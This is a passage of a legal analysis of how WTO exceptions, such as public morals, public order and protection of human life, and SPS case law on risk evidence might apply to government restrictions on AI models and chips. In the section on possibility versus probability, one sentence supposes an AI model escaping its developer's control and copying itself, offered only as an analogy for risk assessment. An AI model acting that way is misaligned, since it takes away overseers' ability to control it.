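Once a measure passes the necessity test, the panel examines how the government applies it. The chapeau of GATS Article XIV refers to discrimination "between countries", but the tribunals in the gambling case compared foreign betting firms with American ones, so the test also covers how a government treats its own industry.

The United States argued that it did not discriminate because it prohibited remote betting by everyone. On appeal, its trade office, USTR, argued that the panel's ruling would let foreigners offer remote gambling in ways that domestic suppliers could not. Antigua tried to show that the United States in fact favored domestic suppliers, using evidence about prosecutions and horse racing.

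Antigua named four American firms that it said took remote bets without punishment. It contrasted them with an Antiguan operator who had modelled his business on one of the four and was convicted in an American court under the Wire Act. The United States answered with statistics showing that most prosecutions under the three statutes concerned gambling entirely within the country. The panel knew of a pending case against one of the American firms but had no evidence about the other three, and it held that the United States had not proved equal treatment.

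The Appellate Body reversed this finding. It reasoned that five cases were weak evidence without knowing how many suppliers there were, what the usual pattern of enforcement was and why prosecutors left particular firms alone. Because the statutes did not distinguish between foreign and domestic suppliers, the panel should have focused on their wording. A complainant in an AI dispute would therefore need much more than one example of a domestic developer that escaped a penalty.

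The United States had more difficulty explaining its treatment of horse racing. The Interstate Horseracing Act allows certain bets between American states, including those placed by telephone or other electronic media where both states permit them. On its face, this let American firms take remote bets that foreign firms could not. The United States replied that the Act, as a civil statute, could not repeal criminal statutes by implication. The panel was not convinced, and the Appellate Body left that finding in place.

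This was the only reason the American defence failed. The Appellate Body found that the United States, which had the burden of proof as the defendant, had not shown that the Act did not exempt American firms, without deciding that it did. It also noted that the United States could have argued that any discrimination was justified, but had not. A defendant that relies only on a claim of equal treatment loses if the complainant finds one plausible exemption. Antigua later won the right to retaliate.

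AI restrictions are likely to contain such exemptions. The discrimination in the gambling case came from a separate law about racing, not from the bans that Antigua challenged. A government defending measure C would therefore have to check its other laws for exemptions that spare domestic models, such as those for research or government contractors. If a domestic model with the same test results stayed on sale, the defence would be weaker than the American one, because the government would be openly allowing at home what it had banned from abroad.

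Governments may still restrict some activities more than others. Antigua complained that the panel had compared remote betting only with other remote betting and ignored the large legal gambling industry in the US. The Appellate Body accepted the narrower comparison because remote betting raised special concerns. By analogy, a government could ban models above a threshold of dangerous capability and allow weaker ones, provided the threshold reflects the danger and does not merely separate foreign developers from domestic ones.

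A government may also need evidence specific to products from a particular country if its case depends on where they come from. Antigua objected that the panel had not examined evidence specific to Antiguan betting. The Appellate Body found this unnecessary because the United States was concerned about remote betting from any source. But a government that claims foreign AI developers are more dangerous than its own would need evidence about those developers.

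Negotiations can matter under the chapeau, although they did not matter for necessity. In *US–Shrimp*, a 1998 ruling on an American import ban meant to protect sea turtles, the Appellate Body faulted the United States for negotiating seriously with some exporting countries but not others. A government applying measure D, which restricts imports from countries with weak AI rules, would risk the same criticism if it offered a safety agreement only to its allies.

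### How often the defence succeeds

Rangel's count of 48 attempts covers every ground in the general exceptions for goods and services, from public morals to customs enforcement, between the founding of the WTO and February 2022. The attempts ended as follows.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Tribunal did not find the exception relevant enough to consider | 8 |
| Measure did not serve the aim in the exception | 9 |
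| Measure was not "necessary" for the aim, or did not "relate to" it | 17 |
| Measure failed the chapeau | 12 |
| Defence succeeded | 2 |

Only two of the 14 measures that reached the chapeau passed it, the lowest success rate of any stage. Both were American, one protecting sea turtles and the other dolphins. They relied on the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which requires only that a measure relate to its aim. Rangel found that 61 per cent of defences failed where the measure had to be necessary, against 37.5 per cent where it only had to relate to its aim. The exceptions for public morals and human life both require necessity, and no defence had succeeded on either ground.

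Rangel's count makes the exceptions look somewhat weaker than they are because it leaves out the dispute over France's asbestos ban. The Appellate Body agreed that the ban met the conditions of the exception for human health. But the tribunal also found no breach, so France did not need the exception, and Rangel does not count the case as a successful defence. It is still the most encouraging precedent for a government that wants to ban a deadly product.

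The defeats in this count also differ in severity. China would have had to reorganise its system of imports to comply, while the United States lost because of how its betting bans related to one racing law. A defeat need not be final, since the United States lost earlier rounds over both of its successful measures and won after revising them. A government whose AI restriction failed under the chapeau could remove the exemption responsible and defend the restriction again.

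Rangel takes this record as evidence that the rules favour commerce, and proposes letting governments judge necessity for themselves and making complainants prove discrimination under the chapeau. This reading is a little weaker when compared with other disputes, because defendants lose about 91 per cent of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, against 96 per cent of those in which they plead an exception. Governments mostly bring cases they expect to win, so defendants would often lose even under generous exceptions.

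Rulings since February 2022 have not improved the record. In March 2024 a panel ruled on Malaysia's challenge to the EU's limits on palm oil biofuel. It accepted the environmental aim but found that the EU had run the scheme in a discriminatory way. In 2026 another panel rejected the United States' public morals defence of clean-energy tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act.

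## Could preventing an AI catastrophe count as protecting public morals?

Before 2026, the range of aims that WTO tribunals accepted as moral only grew. That matters for AI because the public morals clause does not require a government to prove a danger in the way the clause on human life and health does. A government might therefore prefer to call preventing an AI catastrophe a moral duty if it cannot prove that one is likely. No tribunal has considered such a claim, and the 2026 ruling on American tax credits has made it harder to win.

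| Dispute | Concern | Accepted as moral? | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC–Seal Products (2014) | animal welfare | yes | uneven treatment, under the chapeau |
| Colombia–Textiles (2016) | money laundering | yes | necessity not shown |
| Brazil–Taxation (2017) | digital divide, social inclusion | yes | necessity not shown |
| US–Tariff Measures (2020) | theft, misappropriation, unfair competition | yes, in concept | necessity not shown |
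| US–Inflation Reduction Act (2026) | theft, forced labour | yes | measure not designed to protect morals |
| US–Inflation Reduction Act (2026) | unfair competition in a broad sense, coercion | no | no such moral shown |

### Seals and the missing proof of risk

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because many of its citizens thought commercial seal hunting cruel. It exempted products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, products of hunts that manage marine resources, and goods that travellers brought home. Canada and Norway challenged the scheme. The WTO panel found first that the concern about seals existed in EU society, and then that it was a moral concern by the EU's own scale of values.

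Canada argued on appeal that the word "protect" implies a danger, so the EU had to state its exact standard for animal suffering and show that commercial seal hunts fell below it. Canada thought the hunts did not, because Europeans tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2014. It accepted that the clause on life and health may focus on dangers that scientists can investigate, but said methods for assessing risk are of little help in identifying what a society considers wrong. A panel therefore does not have to identify a risk to public morals or determine the exact content of the moral standard. A government may also set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns, so the EU could ban seal products and still allow deer hunting.

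By analogy, a government defending an AI restriction would have to show that its people think it wrong to expose humanity to the risk of an AI catastrophe, but would not have to show how large that risk is. It could also regulate AI more strictly than other hazardous technologies, and a complainant could not defeat the moral claim just by pointing to the difference.

This holding covers only the first step of the defence. The government must still prove that its restriction is necessary, and the difficulty depends on how it describes its aim. If the aim is to stop a catastrophe, a panel will ask how much the restriction lowers the chance of one, so evidence about the risk matters again. If the aim is to keep the public from taking part in something it considers wrong, the proof is easier. The seal panel accepted both kinds of contribution, finding that the ban reduced world demand for seal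 products to some extent and helped Europeans avoid products from seals killed inhumanely. The Appellate Body agreed that the scheme was provisionally necessary and refused to set a minimum contribution for every measure.

The seal ban qualified as a public morals measure. The EU also defended it under the exception for life and health, as a way to protect seals. That defense failed, partly because the EU had never said that protecting seals was its objective, only that it was responding to its public's concern for them.

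In the end the EU lost under the chapeau. Nearly all seal products from Greenland could qualify for the Inuit exception, and the EU could not justify the advantage this gave them over Canadian and Norwegian products. According to the WTO's official summary of the case, the Inuit exception was the main problem. An AI ban with a sympathetic exemption, say for medical research in one allied country, could fail in the same way.

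The Appellate Body did not decide whether the morals clause has a territorial limit, because the parties agreed that the EU had a sufficient link to the seal hunts outside Europe. A government worried about AI development abroad would have a good answer to a territorial objection, because a global catastrophe would kill its own citizens too.

### Money laundering and the digital divide

Colombia had raised tariffs on cheap clothes and shoes, saying that criminals laundered money by importing them at artificially low prices. The panel accepted that fighting money laundering is a moral aim but found that Colombia had not designed the tariff for that purpose. The decree did not mention money laundering, and the only statements that mentioned it came after the dispute had begun.

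The WTO Appellate Body thought the panel had stopped its analysis too early. Under its approach, a measure passes the design step easily, because it only has to be "not incapable" of protecting morals. The closer examination comes in the necessity test. Colombia failed that test because it had not made clear how much the tariff contributed to its aim.

Brazil's case went further from the ordinary meaning of morals. Brazil defended tax breaks that favoured domestic makers of digital television equipment, arguing that they helped poorer people access information. In its 2017 report, *Brazil*, a WTO panel accepted bridging the digital divide and promoting social inclusion as moral aims, but found that Brazil had not shown the discrimination was necessary.

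Scholars disagree about whether this widening went too far. *How to Define 'Public Morals' in WTO Law?*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, criticises the Brazilian ruling for setting an "exceedingly low threshold" and warns of a slippery slope. Serpin, in *The Public Morals Exception*, defends the seal ruling, arguing that the clause has built-in procedural safeguards and that broad discretion is good for the trade system. The record up to 2020 supports Serpin, since every government that got past the first step lost at a later one. But it also means that having an aim accepted as moral helped governments very little in practice.

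### Tariffs on Chinese goods

In 2018 the United States imposed extra tariffs on Chinese goods, and China complained. The United States argued that China had used hacking, coercion and forced technology transfer to take American inventions, and that this offended American standards of right and wrong. As evidence of those standards, it cited its own laws against theft, extortion, hacking, economic espionage and monopoly. It did not try to show that the tariffs complied with the GATT. China replied that the moral argument was an afterthought to cover an economic aim.

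In its 2020 report, the panel interpreted public morals broadly at the first step. It said that a law can qualify without mentioning morals, and that a moral aim may have an economic side, as the fight against fraud does. Norms against theft, misappropriation and unfair competition could therefore count as public morals, "at least at a conceptual level". The panel repeated that the clause does not require a government to identify a risk.

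China and the EU, which took part as a third party, argued that the exception applied only if the moral offence lay in the imported goods themselves or in how producers had made or obtained them. The panel did not adopt this as a rule. It treated the connection between the goods and the moral aim as part of the necessity test, which the defence failed because the United States had not explained how tariffs on the chosen products served that aim. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim* (2021) reports that the panel still gave governments substantial deference on what their morals are.

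Measure C, the ban on a foreign model, would have no trouble on this point because the model itself is the object of the moral concern. Measure D, the restriction on imports from countries without AI safety rules, would be much harder to defend. It relies on the same theory of pressure as the United States, which had argued that its tariffs raised the cost to China of continuing the offensive conduct. The panel did not rule out that a tariff could work this way, but it wanted an explanation for each group of products.

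### The 2026 ruling on tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy through tax credits, with a bonus for projects that used only American steel and iron and a rising share of American components. China complained, and the United States again conceded the breach and relied on the public morals exception. USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) describes these morals as deeply held and finds them in the US Constitution and in laws from the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolisation, to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021.

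Zhou's guest post on the IELP Blog, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, explains how the panel treated the four claimed morals. The panel accepted norms against theft and forced labour, which China did not dispute. It refused to recognise a norm against unfair competition broader than the American competition statutes, because much of the Chinese conduct fell outside them. It also refused to recognise a norm against coercion, because the United States had not said what the norm covered. The finding on forced labour supports the argument in the ILAW Network's *WTO Law Aspects of Import Prohibitions on Products and Services* (2022) that a carefully designed import ban on the products of forced labour could rely on public morals, for goods and services alike.

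The panel also separated norms of right and wrong from norms tied solely to economic values, and it did not treat concerns as moral if officials had labelled them economic or security concerns. This makes it harder to defend AI restrictions on moral grounds, because governments often present them as national security measures. In the tax dispute, the United States itself invoked public morals for the bonus but security for a separate clause that kept "foreign entities of concern" out of the supply chain for subsidised electric cars, according to its summary of its arguments (USTR, 2025). The panel never ruled on that clause because China dropped the claim after Congress ended the credit.

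To counter the American claim, China then submitted US executive orders that sought dominance in energy and AI, along with evidence about the CHIPS and Science Act, which aims to restore American leadership in semiconductors. The panel found that this evidence "cast doubt" on whether the US held a broad moral standard against non-market conduct, as quoted in *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a note for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

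Commentators have read a general rule into this finding. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, treat consistency as a condition of moral credibility, and Zhou concludes that a government cannot do at home what it condemns as immoral abroad. The passage Naidu quotes is narrower than that rule. In it, the panel used American conduct as evidence about whether the moral existed at all. Read that way, the finding is compatible with the seal ruling. Canada did not directly dispute that Europeans cared about seals, so the EU's tolerance of other hunting did not matter.

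The panel also decided that the United States had not designed the credits to protect morals of any kind. Galbraith and Wu describe a choice between testing only whether a measure is "not incapable" of protecting morals and looking for its actual objective in the text, legislative history and structure. The panel chose the second approach, so a measure no longer qualifies just because it happens to serve a moral aim.

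The United States did badly on this test because the Act did not mention morals, and cabinet secretaries and senators had spoken of energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. The Act's structure also weakened the American case. A project that used Chinese steel could still collect the basic credit and lost only the bonus, and a project that used steel from an ally such as Japan lost the bonus too. The panel concluded that such a rule could not express moral disapproval of anyone. It did not examine necessity or the chapeau.

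Afterwards, USTR promised to keep supporting American jobs and pursuing economic and national security, aims the panel had just distinguished from morals.

The United States appealed the ruling in February 2026, so it does not bind even the two parties. Its demanding approach to design is also hard to reconcile with the low threshold that the Appellate Body set in the Colombian case, and a later panel could follow either. But the ruling contains the most recent reasoning on the clause, and a complainant in an AI dispute would cite it.

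### The argument for treating catastrophe as a moral matter

Trade rulings define public morals as a community's own standards of right and wrong. The 2026 panel confirmed that a law criminalising an act can be initial evidence that society thinks the act wrong, as Japan had argued in the 2020 case. Every legal system punishes killing, and many punish people who recklessly endanger others. A government could argue that a developer commits reckless endangerment on a larger scale when it releases a model it knows could help to kill millions. This last step is an inference, but the link to morality is more direct than the link between morality and digital television.

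If humanity died out, the loss would include everyone who would have lived later. It is unclear whether "human life" in a trade treaty's clause on life and health covers people who do not exist yet, but public morals can include duties to them, because a moral standard can protect others besides those who hold it. In the seal case, the EU's public held the standard, and it protected seals in Canada and Norway.

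Governments have also put such duties in writing. The preamble to the US Constitution lists securing liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity" among its aims. UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments including the United States and China recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

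A defendant would then have to show that its own public holds the concern, which was the first question in the seal case. Opinion surveys, parliamentary debates and petitions could all be evidence of this. However, most such evidence would show that people are afraid of AI, and fear is not in itself a moral judgement. A survey on whether developers have a right to impose such a risk on others would be more useful to a panel than one on whether people worry about it.

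Colombia's statements also came too late to carry much weight with its panel, and Naidu concludes from the 2026 ruling that a government defending industrial policy will probably need a legislative record framed in genuinely moral terms. The same would presumably apply to AI, so a legislature that wanted to keep this defence available would have to state, in the law or in the debates before it, whom the restricted conduct wrongs and why.

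### The argument against

A complainant would argue that Article XX(b) already covers threats to human life, and that a government should not avoid that paragraph's conditions by presenting a safety concern as a moral one. The rulings give this objection only modest support. The exceptions overlap in several places, and no tribunal has held that an aim must fit only one paragraph. The gambling panel, for example, treated fraud as a matter of public morals or public order although the GATS mentions fraud in a separate paragraph. However, the 2026 panel insisted on separating moral concerns from economic and security ones, and a later panel might separate safety in the same way.

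A government can also harm its case by choosing the wrong clause. Naidu cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought the United States could have defended its clean-energy credits more plausibly under the exceptions for conservation or for life and health.

The second objection is that countries could use the public morals exception to avoid providing scientific evidence. If public disapproval were enough, an importing country could turn any unproven health scare into a moral concern, and exporters of food and medicines would lose the protection of scientific standards. The Appellate Body did not require proof of risk because, it reasoned, risk assessment cannot establish what is right or wrong. That reasoning does not transfer well to AI, since the moral judgement about AI depends on a factual claim, that a certain system could kill a great many people.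 If the claim is false, there may be nothing wrong with building the system.

The panel in the seal case also considered evidence about suffering in seal hunts and found that the hunts posed risks to animal welfare. A government that invokes public morals to justify an AI restriction should therefore expect a panel to want some evidence of danger, even if the clause sets no threshold for it.

The third objection, that a state racing to build the same systems contradicts itself, has more support in the rulings than the other two. The evidence against the United States in 2026 included an executive order on dominance in AI, and a complainant could reuse it almost unchanged.

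A government might answer that it objects only to building powerful AI without safeguards. This works if its own developers face the same safeguards, so it suits a version of measure C that applies one test to foreign and domestic models. It works poorly for measures A and B, the licences for exporting chips and for foreign access to a model, if domestic customers can buy the same things freely. A government that lets its own companies do what it stops foreigners from doing seems to object to who does it, which is a security concern. Measures A and B would make more sense as a refusal to be complicit, where the exporting country considers it wrong to supply the means of a disaster, just as Europeans did not want to buy the products of cruelty. No tribunal has applied the public morals clause to that kind of reason for limiting exports, and the government would still have to explain why supplying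 domestic developers is not complicity.

Countries without frontier developers are in a better position. If a small importing state bans a foreign model, the complainant cannot point to a domestic AI race, but the state would have to explain why it allows other models that are nearly as capable.

### Does "public order" fit better?

The GATS exception for "public order" fits the fear of an AI catastrophe better than "public morals" does. A footnote limits it to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. A government relying on the public order exception does not have to show that anyone has done something wrong.

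Under the morals clause, a government must prove a moral purpose, but since the seal ruling it does not have to prove a risk. A government that relied on the public order clause instead, because its moral argument looked artificial, would not have to prove a moral purpose but would have to prove a threat.

It is unclear how heavy that burden is. The gambling dispute gives little guidance, because the harms there were familiar. The wording closely resembles that of *Bouchereau*, a 1977 European Court of Justice judgment about when a state may deport a citizen of another member state. That court required a present threat, and held that an earlier criminal conviction counted only as evidence of one. European judgments do not bind WTO panels, but a complainant could use this one to argue that a threat from models nobody has built yet does not qualify. Measure C could probably meet such a standard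 if testers had found that an existing model gives real help with making biological weapons.

The clause exists only in the GATS, so it could not help with measure A. It could help with measure C when users reach the banned model over the internet, and with measure B if a complainant could show a breach at all. In a services dispute, the government could plead both grounds together, as the United States did in the gambling dispute.

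### Sanctions against abusive AI policies

The book chapter *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argues that a government could use public morals to justify sanctions against another country's abusive AI policies. The chapter addresses abuse, such as a state using AI to repress its own people, rather than an accident or attack that kills millions. The 2026 ruling partly helps this argument. The panel accepted forced labour as a moral concern, so the clause can cover wrongs that harm people abroad. A sanction also expresses disapproval in a way that a lost tax bonus cannot.

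Under the ruling, the sanctioning government would also have to define the abuse, because the panel rejected a moral norm against coercion that the United States had left vague. It would need a domestic law against the same conduct, since the panel would not extend a moral norm beyond what American statutes prohibited. If its own police or intelligence services used similar systems, the complainant would have good evidence that the moral norm did not exist. Finally, the sanction would have to apply to the countries that commit the abuse and no others, whereas the steel rule applied to Japan as well as China.

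A ban on imported surveillance equipment from the offending state could meet these conditions if the importing country forbids such surveillance at home. Measure D would be harder to justify under them, because it punishes a government for failing to enforce safety rules, and few countries have laws that treat such a failure as a wrong. An importing government could strengthen its case by first making it an offence for its own developers to release a dangerous model without testing it. It could then argue that it was holding foreign developers to the same standard as its own, but it would still have to explain why the penalty should fall on toys or steel.

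## How do trade tribunals treat harms that are uncertain or very unlikely?

Instead of invoking public morals, a government can argue that its AI restriction protects human life. GATT Article XX(b) and the matching paragraph of the GATS excuse measures necessary for that purpose, but the government must show that a danger exists. Tribunals developed their expectations about proof mainly in disputes over meat, fish and apples.

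### Which rules could apply to AI?

Most of those disputes arose under the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which sets the WTO's basic rules on food safety and animal and plant health. A Jean Monnet Program (2025) teaching unit explains that members may set their own standards but must base them on science. The agreement does not cover AI. Its definition of an SPS measure, which the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia* (2010) quotes in full, lists protection against pests, against diseases that animals or plants carry, and against additives, contaminants, toxins and germs in food, drink or animal feed.

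A complainant might still argue that a ban on a model that helps people make a pathogen serves one of the listed purposes. That argument would probably fail, because the WTO Appellate Body requires a "clear and objective relationship" between the measure and a listed purpose. The danger from such a model comes from a person who follows its advice, not from a shipment of food or plants.

The SPS rulings can therefore guide an AI dispute only by analogy. Article XX(b) could apply directly, and so could Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement if a model counts as a product. The analogy has some authority, because the Appellate Body borrowed from an SPS ruling when it interpreted Article XX(b) in the dispute over France's asbestos ban.

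| | GATT Article XX(b) | TBT Article 2.2 | SPS Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cover AI? | yes | yes, if a model is a product | no |
| Who must prove the case? | the defendant | the complainant | the complainant |
| Formal risk assessment needed? | no | no | yes, with one exception |
| Special clause for missing evidence? | no | no | yes, Article 5.7 |

Lawyers commonly see the SPS Agreement as stricter about evidence than the TBT Agreement. Downes (2015), in *Worth Shopping Around?*, re-examines the assumptions behind the fear that governments will present food rules as technical regulations to escape the SPS Agreement. That agreement does not cover restrictions on AI, so a government that imposes them avoids its evidence requirements but also cannot use its clause for missing evidence.

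### How much proof of danger?

France banned asbestos at the end of 1996. Canada challenged the ban on chrysotile, a type of asbestos that French firms used mostly in cement products, and argued that the panel should have put a number on the risk. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2001, holding that a government relying on Article XX(b) may describe a risk in words or in figures. It was enough that the panel had examined the kind of harm, which included cancers that kill nearly everyone who develops them, and had found that scientists had identified no safe level of exposure for those cancers.

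Canada also wanted the panel to decide by the preponderance of the evidence. The WTO Appellate Body replied that a government may rely in good faith on a scientific opinion that diverges from the majority, so long as it is "qualified and respected". This is the most useful part of the ruling for a government worried about AI, since experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But France did not need to rely on a minority opinion, because all four experts who advised the panel agreed that chrysotile was dangerous, and international health bodies had recognised it as a cause of cancer since 1977. No defendant has yet won under Article XX(b) by relying on a minority of scientists to prove that a danger exists.

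In the 1998 beef hormones case, the United States and Canada challenged an EU ban on meat from cattle raised with any of six growth hormones. The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that some uncertainty always remains, because science can never show that a substance will never cause harm. It held that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not a risk that a government can act on under the SPS Agreement's main rule, but also that a risk does not have to reach any minimum size.

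One of the panel's own experts, Dr Lucier, gave the EU its best evidence. He told the panel that of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Several thousand of those cases might be related to oestrogens from all outside sources, and by his estimate one would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen as prescribed. The panel dismissed this as a statistical range of zero to one in a million. The WTO Appellate Body noted that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 people could develop cancer in an EU of 371 million. (Lucier had spoken only of women, so his own figure implies about half that number.)

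The tribunal rejected Lucier's estimate because it was a single opinion, not based on studies of hormone residues in meat that he had conducted or supervised. It also contradicted the studies that the EU itself had cited, which found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The tribunal did not say that one case in a million was too few to matter. A single AI researcher's personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be open to the same objection.

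The EU also relied on reports showing that these hormones can cause cancer in general. The WTO Appellate Body found the reports relevant but not specific enough, because they did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. By analogy, research showing that advanced AI could be dangerous would not by itself justify a ban on a particular model.

There was almost no evidence on MGA, one of the six hormones. The United States and Canada declined to submit their assessments because the material was confidential and belonged to companies. The EU still lost on MGA because it had no risk assessment to show. An importing government could be in a similar position if a foreign AI developer kept its safety tests secret.

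The EU did win one point that could help justify restrictions on AI. It had argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel thought that such problems had no place in a risk assessment, but the WTO Appellate Body held that governments may consider risks "in the real world where people live and work and die". The EU had not assessed the risk of misuse, so the point did not save its ban. But a government could use the same reasoning to count possible criminal misuse of an AI model as part of its risk.

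### Possibility or probability?

Under the SPS Agreement, a government assessing risks from food evaluates the "potential" for harm. The WTO Appellate Body read "potential" as possibility and criticised the panel for equating it with probability. For pests and diseases, a government must evaluate the "likelihood" that they will enter the country and spread.

In *Australia–Salmon* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body reviewed a ban on fresh salmon from Canada that Australia had imposed to keep out fish diseases. It held that Australia had to evaluate how probable it was that a disease would enter, not just find that entry was possible. The evaluation could be in words or figures, and the probability did not have to reach any minimum. Gaps in knowledge about some of the diseases did not excuse Australia from making this evaluation.

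Article XX(b) mentions neither "likelihood" nor "potential", so a panel reviewing an AI restriction could ask for proof of either. A model that gives out instructions for a weapon is a little like contaminated food, because the harmful content is in the product. A model that might escape its developer's control and copy itself is more like a pest, which has to get in, survive and spread. A panel that followed the salmon ruling would want the government to estimate the likelihood of each step, which would be much harder than showing that escape is possible.

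### Can a government choose zero risk?

In the salmon case, the Appellate Body said that a government must show a real risk, not a purely theoretical one, but may then choose to accept no risk at all.

A country's chosen level of protection can determine whether its ban survives, because any alternative has to provide the same level. France had chosen to "halt" the spread of health risks from asbestos. Canada proposed "controlled use", in which people would keep using asbestos but follow safety practices. The panel found that this could leave a significant risk of disease even when people followed the practices carefully, and that its effectiveness was especially doubtful for builders and people doing home repairs. The WTO Appellate Body concluded that France did not have to accept an alternative that would continue the risk it wanted to stop.

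The ruling makes it harder to argue that screening should replace measure C, the ban on a foreign model. A government that has chosen zero risk of AI help with biological weapons could reject tests or filters that let even a few dangerous answers through.

A government that chooses zero risk for one product does not have to ban everything that carries some risk. Canada objected that the fibres replacing asbestos might be harmful too. The WTO Appellate Body thought it "perfectly legitimate" to stop a very risky product while allowing a less risky one.

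The SPS Agreement limits a member's choice of protection level in two ways. First, the member must state the level clearly enough for a panel to compare alternative measures against it. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the level need not be a number, but it cannot be too vague for that comparison. An aim such as "trustworthy AI" would probably be too vague. Second, a member may not set very different levels for similar risks if the difference is arbitrary and amounts to discrimination or disguised protection. Australia broke this rule by keeping out Canadian salmon while admitting frozen bait herring and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a disease risk. The chapeau of GATT Article XX sets a similar limit.

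### Who judges the science?

After losing the hormones case, the EU commissioned new studies, revised its ban and asked the United States and Canada to stop retaliating. They refused, and the dispute returned to the WTO as *US/Canada–Continued Suspension*. The panel decided for itself which of its scientific experts' views were most convincing, but in 2008 the WTO Appellate Body held that this was not the panel's job.

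According to that ruling, a panel should check that the science comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the standards of the relevant scientific community, even if most scientists do not accept the view. It should then check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results of the risk assessment justify the measure. It should not decide whether the risk assessment is correct. This made it easier for governments to rely on minority science, but the EU did not win, because the Appellate Body could not settle whether the revised ban complied with the agreement.

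This standard would help a government whose AI safety institute had published a careful assessment, because a complainant could not defeat that assessment just by producing more experts who disagreed. But the standard applies under the SPS Agreement, where the complainant has the burden of proof. Under Article XX(b), the defendant has to convince the panel that its measure is necessary, and no ruling requires a panel to give an AI risk assessment the same deference.

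### When the evidence is missing

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows provisional measures when there is too little science for a proper risk assessment. The Appellate Body set out four conditions in a 1999 ruling on Japan's testing rules for imported fruit, and a government must meet all of them:

- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available;
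- it seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Japan breached the last two duties. It had left its rules in place for almost four years after the SPS Agreement took effect, although the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. The length of a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get, so a government might have longer where the science is difficult. Lang (2008) observed that the consequences of breaking these duties were not entirely clear, and warned that the case law could cause trouble for governments designing food safety rules.

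A second Japanese case, *Japan–Apples* (2003), tested what "insufficient" means. Japan restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees, and argued that Article 5.7 also covered doubts that remain after a lot of research. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, in words or figures. Scientists had studied fire blight for a very long time, and the evidence pointed to a negligible risk from mature, healthy-looking apples, so Japan's remaining doubts did not make the evidence insufficient.

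The distinction between insufficient evidence and remaining doubt would be awkward for a government that fears an AI catastrophe. Evidence is missing if nobody has tested a new model, but it may count as sufficient if testers have examined the model thoroughly and still disagree about the danger. A 2006 panel applied this reasoning against European countries that had banned genetically modified crops. It found that they could not claim the evidence was insufficient, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops. A government would have the same trouble if its safety institute cleared a model and another ministry then banned it.

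However, new evidence can reopen the question of whether the science is sufficient. The panel in *Continued Suspension* required a "critical mass" of new findings before science that was once sufficient could become insufficient, but the WTO Appellate Body thought this too inflexible. New studies only have to cast real doubt on whether the existing evidence still supports an objective assessment, not overturn the accepted view. This lower threshold could be important for AI because the field changes so fast.

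The precautionary principle is the idea that a government may act against a serious threat before science has confirmed it. The EU relied on this principle in the hormones case. The Appellate Body declined to say whether it had become a general rule of international law. It said that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, but that the principle does not override the duty to assess risks. It added that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act cautiously when there is a risk of irreversible harm, such as death.

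*A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* (Mercurio and Shao, 2010) finds that WTO tribunals have balanced governments' freedom to take precautions against their duties of transparency and non-discrimination, though the case law has not been smooth. A government defending an AI restriction under the GATT cannot invoke Article 5.7, but it could still write its four conditions into the law. An expiry date and a funded testing programme would help show a panel that the government was trying to find out whether the danger was real.

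### How "negligible" events became frequent ones

The *Australia–Apples* ruling deals most closely with very small probabilities. Australia had banned apples from New Zealand in 1921, two years after fire blight became established in Auckland. In 2007 it agreed to admit them under strict conditions, based on a risk assessment that estimated the probability of each step by which the disease might arrive. New Zealand complained that Australia had exaggerated the danger.

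The assessment forecast that Australia would import between 50 million and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million. It estimated that 3.9 per cent of the apples would carry the fire blight bacterium, and then estimated the chance that an infested apple would pass it to a susceptible plant. For events it labelled negligible, meaning they "would almost certainly not occur", it used a probability range from zero to one in a million. It treated every value in that range as equally likely, so the average was 0.5 in a million.

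The table multiplies these figures. Unlike the Australian assessment, it assumes that every infested apple ends up near a susceptible plant, so it shows the effect of scale and is not an official forecast. The last column uses an upper limit of one in 100 million, which New Zealand gave for comparison.

| Apples imported a year | Infested apples | Expected transfers a year, average chance 0.5 in a million | Expected transfers a year, average chance 0.5 in 100 million |
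|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.95 million | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| 150 million | 5.85 million | about 3 | about 0.03 |
| 400 million | 15.6 million | about 8 | about 0.08 |

In the assessment, an event that would almost certainly not happen occurs about three times a year. Later steps reduced this number, because the apple had to be near a host plant and the disease had to take hold and spread. Even so, New Zealand calculated that the assessment predicted an outbreak about once every 22 years. With the lower limit, it would have predicted one every 2,220 years.

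Under Australia's own tables, the estimated frequency of fire blight outbreaks could determine whether special measures were needed. An outbreak every 22 years is a yearly chance of about 4.5 per cent, which Australia classed as "very low". Combined with consequences it rated "high", this gave a "low" risk, one step above the "very low" risk it was willing to accept. An outbreak every 2,220 years is a yearly chance of about 0.05 per cent, or "extremely low". With the same consequences, the risk would have been "very low", and Australia would have needed no special measures.

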